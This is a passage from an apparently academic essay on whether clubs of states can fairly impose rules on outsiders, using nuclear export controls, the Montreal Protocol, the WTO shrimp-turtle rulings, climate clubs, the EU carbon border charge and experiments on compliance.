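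Outsiders' complaints in the debate helped to bring about real changes, but the debate still fell short of the negotiation among equals that Christiano requires. Most states spoke for four minutes, six days before a vote they could not take part in, on a text that five governments had already spent months settling. One of the concessions, the committee's two-year limit, also did not last. The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee, whose current mandate runs to November 2032.

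### Reports, laws and border posts

By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on their measures to implement the resolution, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The other eight had sent nothing, although the first reports were due in 2004. A report is weak evidence of compliance, however, because a government can list measures it only plans to take.

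Legislation is a better test, and the record there is weaker. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export-control laws. The region has some of the world's busiest ports, and the Council ordered such controls 22 years ago. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in the 1940s, was still preparing a national action plan in April 2026. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions attended a workshop on the plan.

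Lack of money and trained staff probably explains more of the gaps in compliance than resentment does. One delegation warned in the 2004 debate that many states would need technical and material help to comply, according to the UN Security Council's *S/PV.4950 (Resumption 1)*. When the Council discussed the resolution in March 2026, many of its members gave the same explanation for the remaining gaps. They were unlikely to blame their own lack of legitimacy, so their explanation is weak evidence on its own. But the states that objected most strongly in 2004 were among the quicker to legislate. Pakistan passed an export-control act that September, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. In February 2026 India taught more than 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mongolia and Vietnam, how to carry out the resolution.

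India and Pakistan had other reasons to act, since both had large nuclear programmes to protect and wanted better relations with the United States. Even so, their record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a government will be deliberately slow to comply with any rule it had no proper say in.

The Council has recently neglected some of its own work. It had not yet appointed its committee chairs for 2026 when it held its annual discussion that March, so the United States gave the briefing as Council president. Members also urged one another to fill vacancies in the committee's group of experts. A full review is due in 2027.

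Wang argues that the Council learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has mostly avoided legislating in the past decade. Rivalry among the permanent members is at least as likely a cause of this restraint. In 2024, for example, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The next year, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on common conditions of sale. The group had 15 members by 1977 and adopted its first guidelines in 1978, according to *Où va le Groupe des fournisseurs nucléaires*. In slides for a UN conference in May 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) dated its founding to "a nuclear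 explosion" without naming India.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. It keeps one list of nuclear materials and equipment and another of dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. A government that receives an export application checks the item against the lists and may have to refuse or ask for guarantees. The buyer may have to promise to accept inspections, physical security requirements and controls on resale. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2025) explains that the group is a voluntary association and its guidelines are not legally binding.

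The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides everything by consensus, so any participant can block a rule change or a new member. In the 1970s most suppliers wanted to sell only to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. France refused, and the group did not adopt the condition until 1992. The condition shut India out of most nuclear trade, because India could not open all its facilities to inspectors without opening its weapons programme.

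The group also asks non-member countries to adhere to its guidelines by applying the same lists and conditions to their own exports. The lists change often, and adhering countries have to update their own rules to match, though they have no vote on the changes. In 2025, for instance, the group revised its controls on turboexpanders, machines used to cool gases, and extended them to models that run on helium.

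### India's promises and the 2008 waiver

India moved toward the guidelines as part of a bargain with the United States. In July 2005 it promised to put its civilian reactors under international inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and bring its export controls into line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. In return, the United States promised to ask the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception for India.

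The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exemption on 6 September 2008, after three days of intense American diplomacy. According to Military Wiki's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had reservations about how few conditions it contained. The exemption allowed India to buy reactors and uranium for civilian use without signing the NPT. India formally pledged not to pass sensitive nuclear technology to others.

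The waiver provided for the group's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, which is more than most outsiders get, but it did not give India a vote. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on selling technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and made NPT membership one of the conditions. Indian politicians complained that this took back part of what the group had granted three years earlier. Article 37 of the Vienna Convention did not protect India from such a change, because the guidelines were not a treaty.

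India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. The Hans India's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015) lists several factors the group considers, including an applicant's ability to supply nuclear goods, its adherence to the guidelines and its enforcement of export controls. India has a good case on all three. The group also considers membership of the NPT or a similar treaty, which China has insisted should be a firm requirement. Indian officials replied that France had taken part for years before it joined the NPT in 1992. China's foreign ministry answered that France was a founding member and so had never needed admission. That is accurate, but it is an odd defence of a rule meant to identify which countries can be trusted.

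India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and support from countries such as Slovakia does not help much while China objects. A joint statement during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's 2026 visit to Slovakia mentioned Slovakia's "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

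### China and the missile exporters

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. The regime restricts exports of missiles, drones, and the parts and technology for them. Its strictest rules cover systems that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly enough for a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Like the nuclear suppliers, its members decide by consensus and have no treaty.

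China first promised to follow the regime's guidelines in the early 1990s, under pressure from the United States. Washington had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 for selling missile technology to Pakistan, and lifted them after China gave its promise. It imposed new sanctions in 1993 over further sales to Pakistan. China had committed itself to the original 1987 guidelines, and American officials complained that it did not consider itself bound by later revisions. A state that adheres to a group's rules by its own promise can try to limit that promise to one version of the rules, which gives it some protection against rules it did not write but also leaves gaps in the controls.

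China later tightened its rules, publishing missile export regulations in 2002 with a control list that closely resembled the regime's own. In 2004 it applied for membership. The members discussed the application that year but did not agree to admit China, largely because the United States believed that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology abroad. Some opponents in Washington also feared that China would gain access to shared intelligence, escape certain American sanctions that did not apply to members, and obstruct decisions. China remained outside the regime, though it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

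In August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries criticised China for giving too little notice of a missile launch from a submarine in July. They cited the Hague Code of Conduct, a separate voluntary agreement on missile launches. China had told several Pacific countries only hours in advance, and the 41 wanted at least 24 hours, according to Gokce (2026), in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China had never joined the code and was not bound by it, and he described the notice it had given as goodwill, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026). Any state may join the code, so China is outside it by choice and cannot complain of being excluded.

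### Whether exclusion weakens enforcement

India clearly resents following export-control rules without a vote on them, but its resentment has not led to the weak enforcement that critics of supplier groups often say it causes. Its ambassador told the Security Council in 2004 that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries that followed the rules. India has still kept tightening its controls, and it was admitted to the missile regime in 2016 and to two other export-control groups soon afterwards.

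China enforced its missile promise badly for years, but probably not because it resented being excluded. The sales that worried the United States most took place in the early 1990s, a decade before the regime turned China down. China had simpler motives for these sales, which earned money and supplied Pakistan, a close partner. China also improved its written rules while it was still outside the regime.

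What both countries stood to gain better explains their adherence. India got access to uranium and reactors, and could hope for a seat in the supplier groups. China got relief from sanctions, but its companies lost sales its government wanted. This suggests that the groups can secure cooperation through rewards without giving up control, but adherence may fade if the rewards stop. India has waited ten years to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group without relaxing its controls, though it could still lose the 2008 waiver if it relaxed them.

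Evidence from two large countries cannot settle the matter, because both had the lawyers, customs officers and industries to carry out the rules if they chose to. For the many poorer states that still lack export-control laws, limited administrative capacity probably matters more than resentment or reward.

### Whether a suspected proliferator would block the rules

The opposite worry is that a government suspected of spreading weapons would use a vote to sabotage the controls. Pakistan in 2004 comes close to a direct test of this. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted in its report on the debate that Pakistan had recently admitted Khan was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. Two months after the admission, Pakistan had a seat on the Council that was to write the rules against such networks.

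Pakistan criticised the draft of Resolution 1540, won changes and voted for the result. Some of those changes suited it well, above all the word "henceforth", which meant the resolution did not cover A. Q. Khan's past dealings. The central duties survived, and Pakistan then had to apply them at home. But Pakistan had one vote in fifteen and no veto, so it could not have stopped the resolution alone. The case shows that a suspected proliferator can help write the rules without wrecking them when a majority can outvote it.

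The worry is more serious under a consensus rule. Since joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China has sold several reactors to its partner Pakistan, which does not accept inspection of all its facilities. China said an agreement made before it joined covered the sales. Other members disputed this but could not stop them. China has also used its position to keep out its rival India. But it has not halted the group's work. The group has continued to update its lists since China joined, and it tightened its rules on enrichment in 2011.

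Members not suspected of spreading weapons have also blocked decisions. France held up the inspection condition for years, partly to protect its nuclear exports. In 2015 Italy delayed India's entry to the missile regime, reportedly because India was holding two Italian marines accused of killing fishermen. Letting a large majority decide would have prevented both delays, while keeping suspected proliferators out would not have. But China and the United States would probably be reluctant to give up their vetoes. As a member of the missile regime, India can now block China there, just as China blocks India among the nuclear suppliers.

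## Trade measures against non-members: ozone, shrimp and climate clubs

The nuclear suppliers can set terms for outsiders because few other countries make what they sell. Environmental clubs have relied more on their importance as trading partners. The governments that agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer also agreed to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that did not join. Two years later, the United States passed a law against importing shrimp from countries whose protection of sea turtles did not match its own. The economist William Nordhaus has since proposed a tariff on imports from countries that do not put a high enough price on carbon emissions. These measures differ mainly in what an outsider must do to escape the penalty and whether anyone negotiated with it first.

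### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its parties to cut their use of CFCs and to freeze their use of the main halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. A country that stayed out could have kept making these chemicals and selling them to the parties, while still benefiting from the parties' efforts to protect the ozone layer.

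*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on a possible plastics treaty, says such bans give outsiders a reason to join and stop them from free-riding. According to Brack, who wrote a study of the Protocol's trade rules, the ozone negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of those rules. Some thought it was to bring in as many countries as possible, while others thought it was to stop industry from moving to countries outside the treaty.

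The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the text of the bans as later amended. Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990, and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products that contained the chemicals, and any party that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-parties. Parties promised not to subsidise exports of equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals, though they could still export equipment that reduced emissions. Some proposals for frontier AI include a similar ban on importing uncertified systems.

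A non-party could avoid the trade bans without joining the Protocol. Under Article 4, paragraph 8, parties could trade with it if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the Protocol's controls and it had submitted the required data. Full compliance meant complying with Article 4 too, so a country seeking the exemption had to apply the bans to other non-parties. A briefing note from the Global Atmosphere Division gave non-parties until 31 March 1993 to declare their compliance and submit the data.

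A country that adheres in this way gets a defined reward, which is more than India gets from the Nuclear Suppliers Group for following its rules. But the parties decided whether a country qualified, and an exempted country had no vote when they changed the controls. Parties could vote, but two-thirds of them can tighten the timetable for chemicals already covered, and the change binds even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each party may decline. Paragraph 9 treats a party that declines as a non-party for that chemical, so the trade bans apply to it as well.

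### Why the holdouts joined

The trade bans did not bring in the countries that mattered most for the future of the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could already delay the cuts by ten years. Even so, DeSombre (2000) recounts in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the only major CFC users among developing countries to join before the London negotiations were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela. By one estimate at the time, China and India alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008.

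DeSombre argues that a trade ban threatens only countries that need to trade. A country that wanted CFCs but could not make them had good reason to join, because members would soon stop selling to it. China and India could make their own CFCs. If they had stayed out, they could also have supplied other non-members, and the ban might have created a rival trading bloc.

In the London Amendments of 1990, richer parties therefore agreed to pay into what became the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost to developing countries of switching to other chemicals. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. If the committee cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other. China joined the Montreal Protocol soon afterwards and India followed in 1992. By early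 1999 the richer countries had contributed more than $847 million to the fund.

By September 1999 the Protocol had 170 parties, according to DeSombre, and its membership later became universal. The timing suggests that money was decisive for China and India but does not prove it, because the import ban took effect in the same year as the London agreement and both governments knew that the export ban was coming. Trade restrictions also hurt outsiders more as membership grows, because they have fewer countries left to trade with.

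*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised trade ratified the Protocol's amendments faster. This association may not be causal, since governments that open their markets may be quicker to sign treaties in general. The trade bans probably explain why many small importing countries joined and why few members wanted to leave, but they would not have produced universal membership without the Fund.

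The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and once international limits looked likely, some of them developed substitutes they could profit from selling. The Fund had difficulties, though. In 1996 China asked it for money to convert one halon plant while building others, which the rules then allowed. The Fund's committee later refused such requests.

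The Protocol has a good claim to legitimacy from an outsider's point of view. China and India negotiated their terms of entry and got a real share of control over the money. Their bargaining power came partly from their capacity to do damage, which isn't a legitimate stake in Christiano's sense, but poorer countries without that capacity received the same kind of help.

### Shrimp, turtles and the 1998 ruling

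Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. The United States requires its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape. A 1989 law, Section 609, banned shrimp imports from countries that the State Department had not certified as protecting turtles comparably.

The State Department at first applied the law only to 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to equip their boats. In December 1995 an American court ordered it to apply the ban worldwide from 1 May 1996, which left other countries four months to equip theirs. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization.

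The WTO's agreement on trade in goods (GATT) generally forbids import bans but allows exceptions, including one for conserving exhaustible natural resources. A government using an exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail. In a 1991 dispute over tuna and dolphins, a panel warned that if countries could ban imports because of the exporter's environmental policies, any government could impose its own standards on others. GATT members never adopted the panel's report, according to the WTO's guide to environmental disputes.

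The WTO's Appellate Body took a more permissive view in 1998. It accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, and that a country may sometimes make access to its market depend on a policy it chose alone. The United States lost because of how it had applied its law.

One problem was that, in practice, officials certified only countries whose programmes were essentially the same as the American one. They even turned away shrimp caught with approved devices if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The WTO ruling also found the procedure poor. Applicants had no formal hearing and no appeal, and the United States left rejected countries off the published list without telling them why they had failed.

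The judges also objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not with others. It concluded a turtle convention with countries in the Americas in September 1996, but did not propose talks to any of the four complainants until after that, months after the ban began. Those efforts seem to have gone no further than an exchange of documents. The United States had also worked much harder to help the 14 countries adopt the devices.

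The judges noted that Section 609 itself required the American government to start negotiations as soon as possible with every country whose fishing might harm the turtles. Protecting turtles also takes cooperation, because they migrate through many countries' waters. Governments had agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that measures against cross-border environmental problems should rest on international consensus as far as possible, and the convention in the Americas showed that negotiation could work. Negotiation was less coercive than a ban, and the United States had used it with some countries, so the judges concluded that it could not justify going straight to a ban with the rest.

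The complaint does not seem to have been mainly about money. Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the embargo had a negligible effect on India's shrimp exports. Thailand told a WTO meeting that it had brought the case more because one country had acted alone than for its own economic interest.

### What changed by 2001

The United States kept Section 609 and the ban, but in 1999 it issued new guidelines that let a country qualify without turtle excluder devices if it showed that its own programme was comparably effective. Officials had to consider differences in local fishing conditions. A country that seemed likely to fail would receive an explanation, advice on how to qualify, and a chance to send more information.

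The Americans also began to negotiate with the countries they had ignored. In October 1998 they sent a document with possible elements of a regional agreement to governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. They then took part in meetings in Malaysia and Australia, and contributed to a memorandum on protecting turtles that came into effect in September 2001.

Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could ban anything. Otherwise, it said, a government could offer to negotiate over its own standards, fail to reach agreement, and impose them anyway. In *United States* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument because requiring an agreement would have given every country in the talks a veto. The United States had to make comparable efforts with each group of exporters, devoting similar resources and energy to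 each, but it did not have to reach an agreement. The judges upheld the ban on condition that the United States continued to make serious, good-faith efforts to reach one.

### The duty to negotiate

The two rulings give outsiders a right that they lacked in most of the earlier cases. Before a government uses an import ban to make foreigners follow its environmental policy, it should try seriously to reach agreement with the countries affected, and it should keep trying while the ban is in force. It should accept other methods that work as well as its own, hear each country's case and explain its decision. The Security Council's four-minute speeches on Resolution 1540 would hardly count as serious negotiation under these rulings.

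In some ways the result is close to Christiano's position, since outsiders must have a chance to negotiate but cannot block a worthwhile scheme merely by refusing. It is weaker on fairness, because the judges compared how hard the United States had tried in each region and did not ask whether bargaining power was equal. Malaysia's worry therefore has some merit, since a large importer can negotiate patiently, knowing that its ban will stay in place if the talks fail.

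The legal basis is also narrower than the principle, because the rulings rest on a rule against discrimination. A government might therefore argue that it may ignore other countries as long as it treats them all the same. The 1998 judges would probably have rejected this argument, since they criticised American officials for deciding unilaterally as well as for treating countries unequally. But they also relied on the instructions in Section 609, and another country's law may contain nothing similar.

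The judges may have been the most valuable part of the arrangement. In Rawls's theory and in the Financial Action Task Force, the club decides whether an outsider has met its standards. Here, outsiders could challenge the most powerful importer before judges it did not control, and win. Some governments still thought the judges had taken too much power. *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction* (Raghavan, 1998) reports that a range of WTO members attacked the judges in unusually harsh terms at the meeting that adopted the first ruling. The United States later blocked new appointments, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

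### Nordhaus's climate club

The temptation to free-ride is stronger for climate change than for ozone or turtles, because cutting emissions is expensive and most of the benefit goes to other countries. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) uses a simple model in which countries differ only in size. A country that considers only itself sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If a ton does $25 of damage and the country produces a tenth of world output, its price is $2.50. The average price across all countries is roughly a tenth of the efficient level.

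Voluntary agreements do little better. As more countries join, the group's best carbon price rises, and so does each member's gain from leaving. In the model, when all countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. When Nordhaus started a larger simulation with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the group always collapsed.

His solution is a club whose members all charge at least an agreed carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The purpose of the tariff is to make staying out expensive, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into a particular product. A country then joins if

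ΔA − ΔD < ΔT

Here ΔA is a country's extra cost of cutting emissions as a member, and ΔD is the climate damage it avoids by joining. ΔT is the effect of membership on its trade, including the tariff losses it avoids and anything it gains by charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders. If we leave out that gain, a country joins when the net cost of cutting emissions is less than the tariff loss it avoids.

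Nordhaus calculates the American case for a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 4% and a club that already includes all other high-income countries. In 2011 dollars, the United States would spend $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions as a member and $0.3 billion as an outsider, a difference (ΔA) of $11.6 billion. Joining would reduce its climate damage by $3.4 billion, leaving a net cost of $8.2 billion. As an outsider it would lose $15.6 billion from members' tariffs, so avoiding them would be reason enough to join. As a member it would also gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on non-members. The total trade benefit of joining (ΔT) is therefore $52.3 billion, and the net gain is $44.1 billion.

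The largest figure in this example, $36.7 billion, comes from trade with poorer countries, since all the high-income countries are members. A club that earns this much from non-members has less reason to make joining easy. In the model the gain disappears once everyone joins, but a real club might prefer to stop admitting countries before then.

Nordhaus simulated 44 versions of the club for 15 countries and regions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, nobody joined. Thirty-eight versions settled into a stable coalition, and in the other six the membership kept changing.

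| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Simulated coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 join at fairly low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | Nine join at a 1% tariff, and all 15 at slightly higher ones |
| $50 | 36% | About three join at 2%, in shifting combinations, and 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About four join at 9%, in shifting combinations, and some stay out even at 10% |

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply while the tariff penalty does not. The penalty is also small when the club has few members, as it was at first for countries outside the ozone treaty. This limitation is serious because in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $190, almost twice the highest price in these 44 simulations. A club with a lower price could still be useful, but it would not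 come close to solving the problem.

Nordhaus finds that every region would prefer a club with a modest carbon price to no club, even regions that stay out and pay the tariff, because they benefit from the members' emissions cuts. If that is right, outsiders have little to complain about at a modest price, but countries want very different prices. If emissions do $25 of damage a ton, the price that is best for each in the model is $9 for South Africa, $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. South Africa depends heavily on coal and would do worse under a price much above $18 than under none, so whoever writes the rules would decide whether it gains or loses. Nordhaus suggests exempting the poorest countries, but would expect middle-income ones to meet the same terms as everyone else.

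The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would secure this by changing trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he warns that the scheme could endanger open trade. Under existing law, his tariff would have the same fault the judges found in the shrimp ban, because a clean factory in a non-member country would pay the same as a dirty one. A permanent change would be hard to get because amending the GATT articles on equal treatment and tariff limits requires every WTO member's acceptance, including that of members facing the tariffs. Nordhaus also leaves out voters' reactions, which survey experiments on climate clubs have examined.

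### The European Union's carbon border charge

The European Union has adopted the kind of measure that Nordhaus rejected. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of these goods must already hold permits for their emissions, and the charge is meant to stop them from losing business to foreign competitors that do not pay for theirs.

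Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and European permits cost €80 per tonne. Once the charge applies in full, the importer will owe €160. If the steelmaker has already paid a carbon price of €20 per tonne at home, the importer will owe €120. If the steelmaker halves its emissions, the charge also halves, whatever its government does. The charge depends on how a product was made, so a clean producer in a country without a climate policy can largely escape it.

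Nordhaus objects that such charges give governments little reason to join a club. Most emissions come from things a country does not export, such as electricity for its own homes, and a border charge does not cover them. He is probably right that it cannot replace a general penalty. But a government that introduces its own carbon price can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe, and some have moved toward doing so. In 2025 China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Türkiye passed a law to set up its own market. Both had other reasons to act, and Chinese permits were far cheaper than European ones.

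India, China, Russia and other exporters object that the EU wrote the rule alone and that the rule shifts the cost of climate policy onto poorer countries. They point out that the UN climate treaty calls for rich countries to do more. The EU gives the least developed countries no general exemption, and it has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund to return the revenue to them automatically. Exporters also complain that the EU deducts only carbon prices from the charge and gives no direct credit for other climate regulations. This complaint resembles the one in the shrimp case but is weaker, because a regulation that reduces a factory's emissions also reduces the charge.

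The EU fully exempts countries that take part in its carbon market or link their own to it, as Switzerland has done. Switzerland again avoids a penalty by keeping its rules close to those of a union in which it has no vote.

The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, after more than two years in which importers only had to report emissions. It is still small for most goods and will rise until 2034, as the EU withdraws the free permits it gives its own industries. Under changes adopted in October 2025, importers will start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. The same changes exempted most small importers.

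Russia began a WTO dispute over the charge in May 2025, but without a working Appellate Body, the losing side could leave the case unresolved by appealing. Other exporters have pursued talks. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, governments agreed to hold dialogues on trade measures, though these cannot change the European rules. India got a firmer commitment in its trade agreement with the EU, concluded in January 2026, which promises it any flexibility on the charge that the EU gives to others. This is close to the equal treatment that the shrimp exporters won from the judges in 1998, but India could offer access to a very large market in return, and most countries that pay the charge cannot.

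## Experiments on obeying and enforcing rules one had no say in

India followed the nuclear suppliers' guidelines without a vote on them, but it also wanted uranium. Governments on the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist changed their laws because they feared losing foreign capital. Cases like these cannot show whether exclusion itself makes anyone less willing to comply, because the governments had other reasons to comply. To test that, researchers have to keep the rule the same and change only who chose it. Economists have done this in laboratories, mostly with students playing for small sums. Political scientists have used surveys to study how much the public's view of an international body depends on who takes part in it.

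### A vote that the computer could overrule

Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they drew up themselves, and tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite both findings but point out that voting may explain little of either, because villages that write their own rules may already have been more cooperative.

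The researchers put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to separate the two explanations. In each round the computer paired up the members of a group, and each player chose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. Someone who defected against a cooperator got 60 and left the other player with 10, so a player always earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did. By the tenth round only 7% of students cooperated.

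The students then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. With the fine, a student earned more by cooperating than by defecting if the partner cooperated, but not if the partner defected. The computer randomly chose whether to count a group's votes. If the votes were not counted, it randomly chose whether to impose the fine. Everyone learned whether the fine applied and whether the group or the computer had decided.

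In the first round with the fine, 72% of students cooperated if their group had chosen it and 50% if the computer had. Some of that gap came from selection, because groups that chose the fine had more members who voted for it, and those members were more cooperative. The computer overrode votes at random, so we can compare students who voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated when the vote brought it in and 58% when the computer did. These students had all wanted the fine and faced the same payoffs, so selection cannot explain the difference. Students in groups that chose the fine also knew that it had support, which might have made them expect more cooperation, but Dal Bó and colleagues tested and rejected this explanation.

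Students who had voted against the fine at first cooperated about as often when their group imposed it (41%) as when the computer did (42%). In some later rounds they cooperated more under a fine their group had chosen, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but the effect faded. A club of states that gives sceptical outsiders a vote they are bound to lose may therefore gain little compliance from it.

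Most of the fine's effect did not depend on the vote. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. About 36 of those points came from the fine itself, 14 from the group having chosen it, and 4 from existing differences between the two sets of groups (selection).

*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) confirmed the 2010 result with a different statistical method. The paper found no such effect in another experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may matter mainly when people need each other's cooperation, as governments do in climate policy, but one null result is weak evidence for that limit.

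### People who never had a vote

Everyone in the Brown experiment voted, even if the computer then ignored their votes. Langenbach and Tausch (2017), in *Inherited Institutions*, came closer to an outsider's position by binding some people to a rule that others had voted on. They put 300 participants in Bonn into groups of three and gave each person 20 points to keep or pay into a common pool. Each point in the pool paid half a point to every member, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor. Under the proposed rule, anyone who paid in fewer than 20 points lost 4 points, which was too little to make contributing profitable.

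Some of the first groups voted on the rule, and a random draw decided for the others. Each later group inherited an earlier group's outcome and learned how it had been decided. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 points.

| | Rule adopted by vote | Rule adopted by random draw | Rule rejected by vote | Rule rejected by random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First groups | 14.33 | 10.05 | 4.03 | 8.10 |
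| Later groups | 10.94 | 10.45 | 4.70 | 7.93 |

People who had adopted the rule by vote contributed more than people who got it from a draw, partly because of selection. Among people who inherited the rule, contributions did not differ detectably between those whose predecessors had voted for it and those whose predecessors had got it from a draw (p = 0.846). A club that decides democratically among its own members should therefore probably not expect outsiders to comply more because of it. The inheritors also showed no sign of resenting a rule that other people had voted for. With 48 and 42 people in the two conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

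The small fine also did not significantly raise contributions among people who had not chosen it, compared with people whom the draw had left without a rule. A weak penalty may therefore work only when people have a say in it, whereas the larger fine at Brown worked fairly well even when the computer imposed it. Voting the rule down had a more lasting effect than adopting it. When earlier groups had rejected the rule, their successors contributed less, perhaps because they took the vote as a sign that people did not intend to cooperate.

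In *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2022) took the vote away from some participants. They ran the experiment online in sessions of 100 people, half of whom would receive tickets for a £100 lottery. Each participant had to decide whether to share tickets with someone who had none. Beforehand, they voted on whether a rule should ask everyone to share or ask everyone not to. Nobody enforced the rule. In one version, people with low household incomes could not vote. In another, people had to pay to vote, and in a third, the researchers paid people to reverse their votes.

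After a clean election, the rule in favour of sharing reduced the number of people who refused to share by more than 60%. Interference with the vote halved that effect, which left the rule no more effective than one the researchers had imposed. The halving is an average across all three kinds of interference, so it does not measure the effect of exclusion alone. But compliance fell especially among people who had lost their vote and people who thought the result was biased. The effects were larger among participants from relatively democratic countries, so they may not predict well how officials of a dictatorship would react.

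The rule against sharing cut giving by about half regardless of how it came about, largely because people wanted to do what they thought others were doing. It also didn't require anyone to give anything up. The rules that clubs want outsiders to follow usually do require that, so the result for the rule in favor of sharing is probably more relevant.

In Bonn and online, people without a fair vote complied about as well as people under a rule that nobody had voted on. They lacked the extra willingness to comply that comes from taking part, but they did not rebel. If governments behaved similarly, a club that excluded them would lose some voluntary cooperation without necessarily provoking defiance, although the participants in these experiments had no way to retaliate.

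### Enforcers and the people they punish

In *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, Marcin, Robalo and Tausch (2016) studied the people who enforce rules. They formed 76 groups in Bonn, each with three players and one potential enforcer. In every round, a player could either keep 70 points or contribute them, which gave each of the three players 42 points. The enforcer could assign up to nine penalty points to each player who contributed nothing. Each penalty point took one point from the enforcer and three from the player. A player could therefore lose at most 27 points, just below the 28 gained by not contributing.

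The three players voted on whether to have an enforcer, and the computer could again overrule them. The main comparison is between two sets of 23 groups. In both sets, most players wanted an enforcer and got one, but the vote decided this in one set and the computer decided it in the other. Enforcers the computer had imposed assigned an average of 3.62 penalty points, compared with 1.30 for those the players had chosen.

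Chosen enforcers seem to have been milder because they expected more from each penalty. Those who punished at all expected one penalty point to produce 2.6 extra contributions, while imposed enforcers expected 0.7. Penalties worked better in groups that had chosen their enforcer, though apparently by much less than the enforcers expected. Over the whole game, the two sets of groups did not differ significantly in contributions or earnings, so harsher punishment made up for the missing vote. A club may likewise be able to get the same compliance from outsiders, but it would need tougher sanctions.

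In another 13 groups, most players had voted against having an enforcer, but the computer imposed one anyway. These enforcers assigned an average of 1.44 penalty points, compared with 3.62 in groups that had wanted an enforcer. The difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests that when a state must apply a club's rule at home, officials who know that local firms never wanted the rule may enforce it leniently.

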